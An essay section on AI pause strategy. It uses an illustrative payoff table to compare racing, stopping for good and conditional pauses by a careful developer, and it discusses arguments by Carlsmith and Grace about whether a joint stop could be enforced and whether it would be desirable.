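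The two sets of analogies differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger humanity, but a doomsday device is dangerous whoever owns it. The nuclear comparison is closer to AI, but a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades as a deterrent without using them, whereas the danger Alexander and Pace both fear from superintelligence begins when someone builds it.

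Pace's Mexican example makes stopping look easier than it is, though, because it concerns what a government should do after it has defeated the cartels. With no rival left, the replacement argument no longer applies. The doomsday company is a better comparison because its rival is still at work. That example also leaves open how much the company's advantage in safety would reduce the risk, which is what Alexander most wants to know.

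### When each choice comes out best

A small example can separate these disagreements. A careful developer who is slightly ahead of a less careful rival can keep racing, stop for good, or stop for three months and resume unless the rival has also stopped. The table gives invented figures for the percentage chance that the world avoids a catastrophe, for each choice and each of three kinds of rival.

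| What the careful developer does | The rival never stops | The rival stops only if the careful developer would otherwise resume | The rival hurries only when it has a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stops for good | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| Stops for three months, then resumes unless the rival has stopped | 55 | 90 | 55 |

If a rival will never stop, the careful developer's best option is to race. If it left for good, the rival would win with worse precautions, and pausing for even three months would shrink the careful developer's lead.

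The conditional pause is best against the rival in the middle column, which would like to win unopposed but would rather see both companies stop than go on racing. If the careful developer stops for good, this rival has no reason to stop. The threat to resume gives it one. (A rival that would follow any halt scores 90 with either kind of pause.)

Stopping for good works best against a rival that cuts corners only because it has a competitor, like the first company in the adapted race model. With no competitor, that rival still builds the system but takes its time. A three-month pause doesn't help, because the rival starts hurrying again as soon as the other company returns.

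The careful developer doesn't know which rival it faces. Let *p* be the probability that the rival would stop in return for a conditional pause. The conditional pause then scores 55 + 35*p* on average, which is better than racing's 60 if *p* is more than one in seven, or about 14%. In general, if a failed pause costs *c* points compared with racing and a successful one gains *g*, pausing is better than racing when

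*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

Here *c* is 5 and *g* is 30. If the developer had such a short lead that a failed pause would put it well behind, *c* might be 15, and *p* would have to be more than a third.

Stopping for good requires a stronger belief. Let *u* be the probability that the rival hurries only because it has a competitor. Stopping for good scores 40 + 35*u*, so it beats racing only when *u* is more than about 57%. This threshold assumes the rival is much less careful. If leaving the rival without a competitor scored 55 instead of 40 in the first two columns, the threshold would fall to 25%. The lower threshold may fit Anthropic better, because its most likely replacements, OpenAI and Google, have similar safety grades.

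The threshold also depends on how hard people think alignment is. Someone as pessimistic as Habryka might give racing a score of 10, a failed pause 9 and a joint stop 90. A conditional pause would then be worthwhile if there were even a 1.2% chance that the rival would join. Someone with Alexander's view of the risks might choose 75, 65 and 95, and would need a 33% chance. If both thought the rival was 10% likely to join, the pessimist would pause and the optimist would keep going.

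Alexander could add that a pause now gives up more than its length suggests, because the company could have used the same lead later for research with better AI. That is a reason to give *c* a higher value. Irving could answer that the company might learn from a pause now which kind of rival it has, while it can still use the information. The table includes neither effect, since it treats the pause as a single decision.

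### What could go wrong with a joint stop

The score of 90 for a joint stop assumes that the stop holds and that people use the time well. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, gives reasons to doubt both in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He supports restraint in principle, because making AI safe takes time even if AI does most of the research. He writes that in effect "our plan is to die" if survival requires slowing down and people refuse to do it.

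He is less confident about what governments could enforce. The largest AI systems need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, which gives governments some control. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and that work is much harder to monitor. Any chips outside the agreement would become more dangerous every year, so countries that distrusted each other would worry more and more about a secret project.

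Forbidding further progress, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, is also easier than deciding when it may continue. To decide that, countries would need shared institutions that could test new systems and approve the next step, perhaps without learning each other's trade secrets. Such institutions might bring AI development under the control of a few people. A badly designed agreement could also give authoritarian governments an advantage. And if chips and methods piled up during a pause, progress afterwards might be so fast that society couldn't adapt.

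These problems mean the right score for a joint stop may be well below 90, but they don't make racing safe. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks people around her worry too much about stopping for too long. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that a society that paused AI would be unlikely to forget about something so useful. She compares the fear of never restarting to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can't get warm again.

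Her comparison works if the danger is as obvious as fire. It has little force for someone who thinks AI would probably turn out well, or who worries that the country that kept going would use its advantage to dominate everyone else. Alexander made a related point about the second worry in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker proposes that America and China pause together and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead. That objection applies to a unilateral pause, and the first speaker would rather discuss whether China would agree to a joint one and whether China would cheat.

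Carlsmith thinks there is a strong case for what he calls building the brakes, so that governments can restrain AI if the evidence of danger gets stronger. A developer can help without stopping its own training, by supporting ways to track large collections of chips, letting inspectors see its training runs, and paying for research into how to check a rival's compliance without exposing the rival's secrets. If its rivals accept the same inspections, it will no longer have to guess whether they would stop too.
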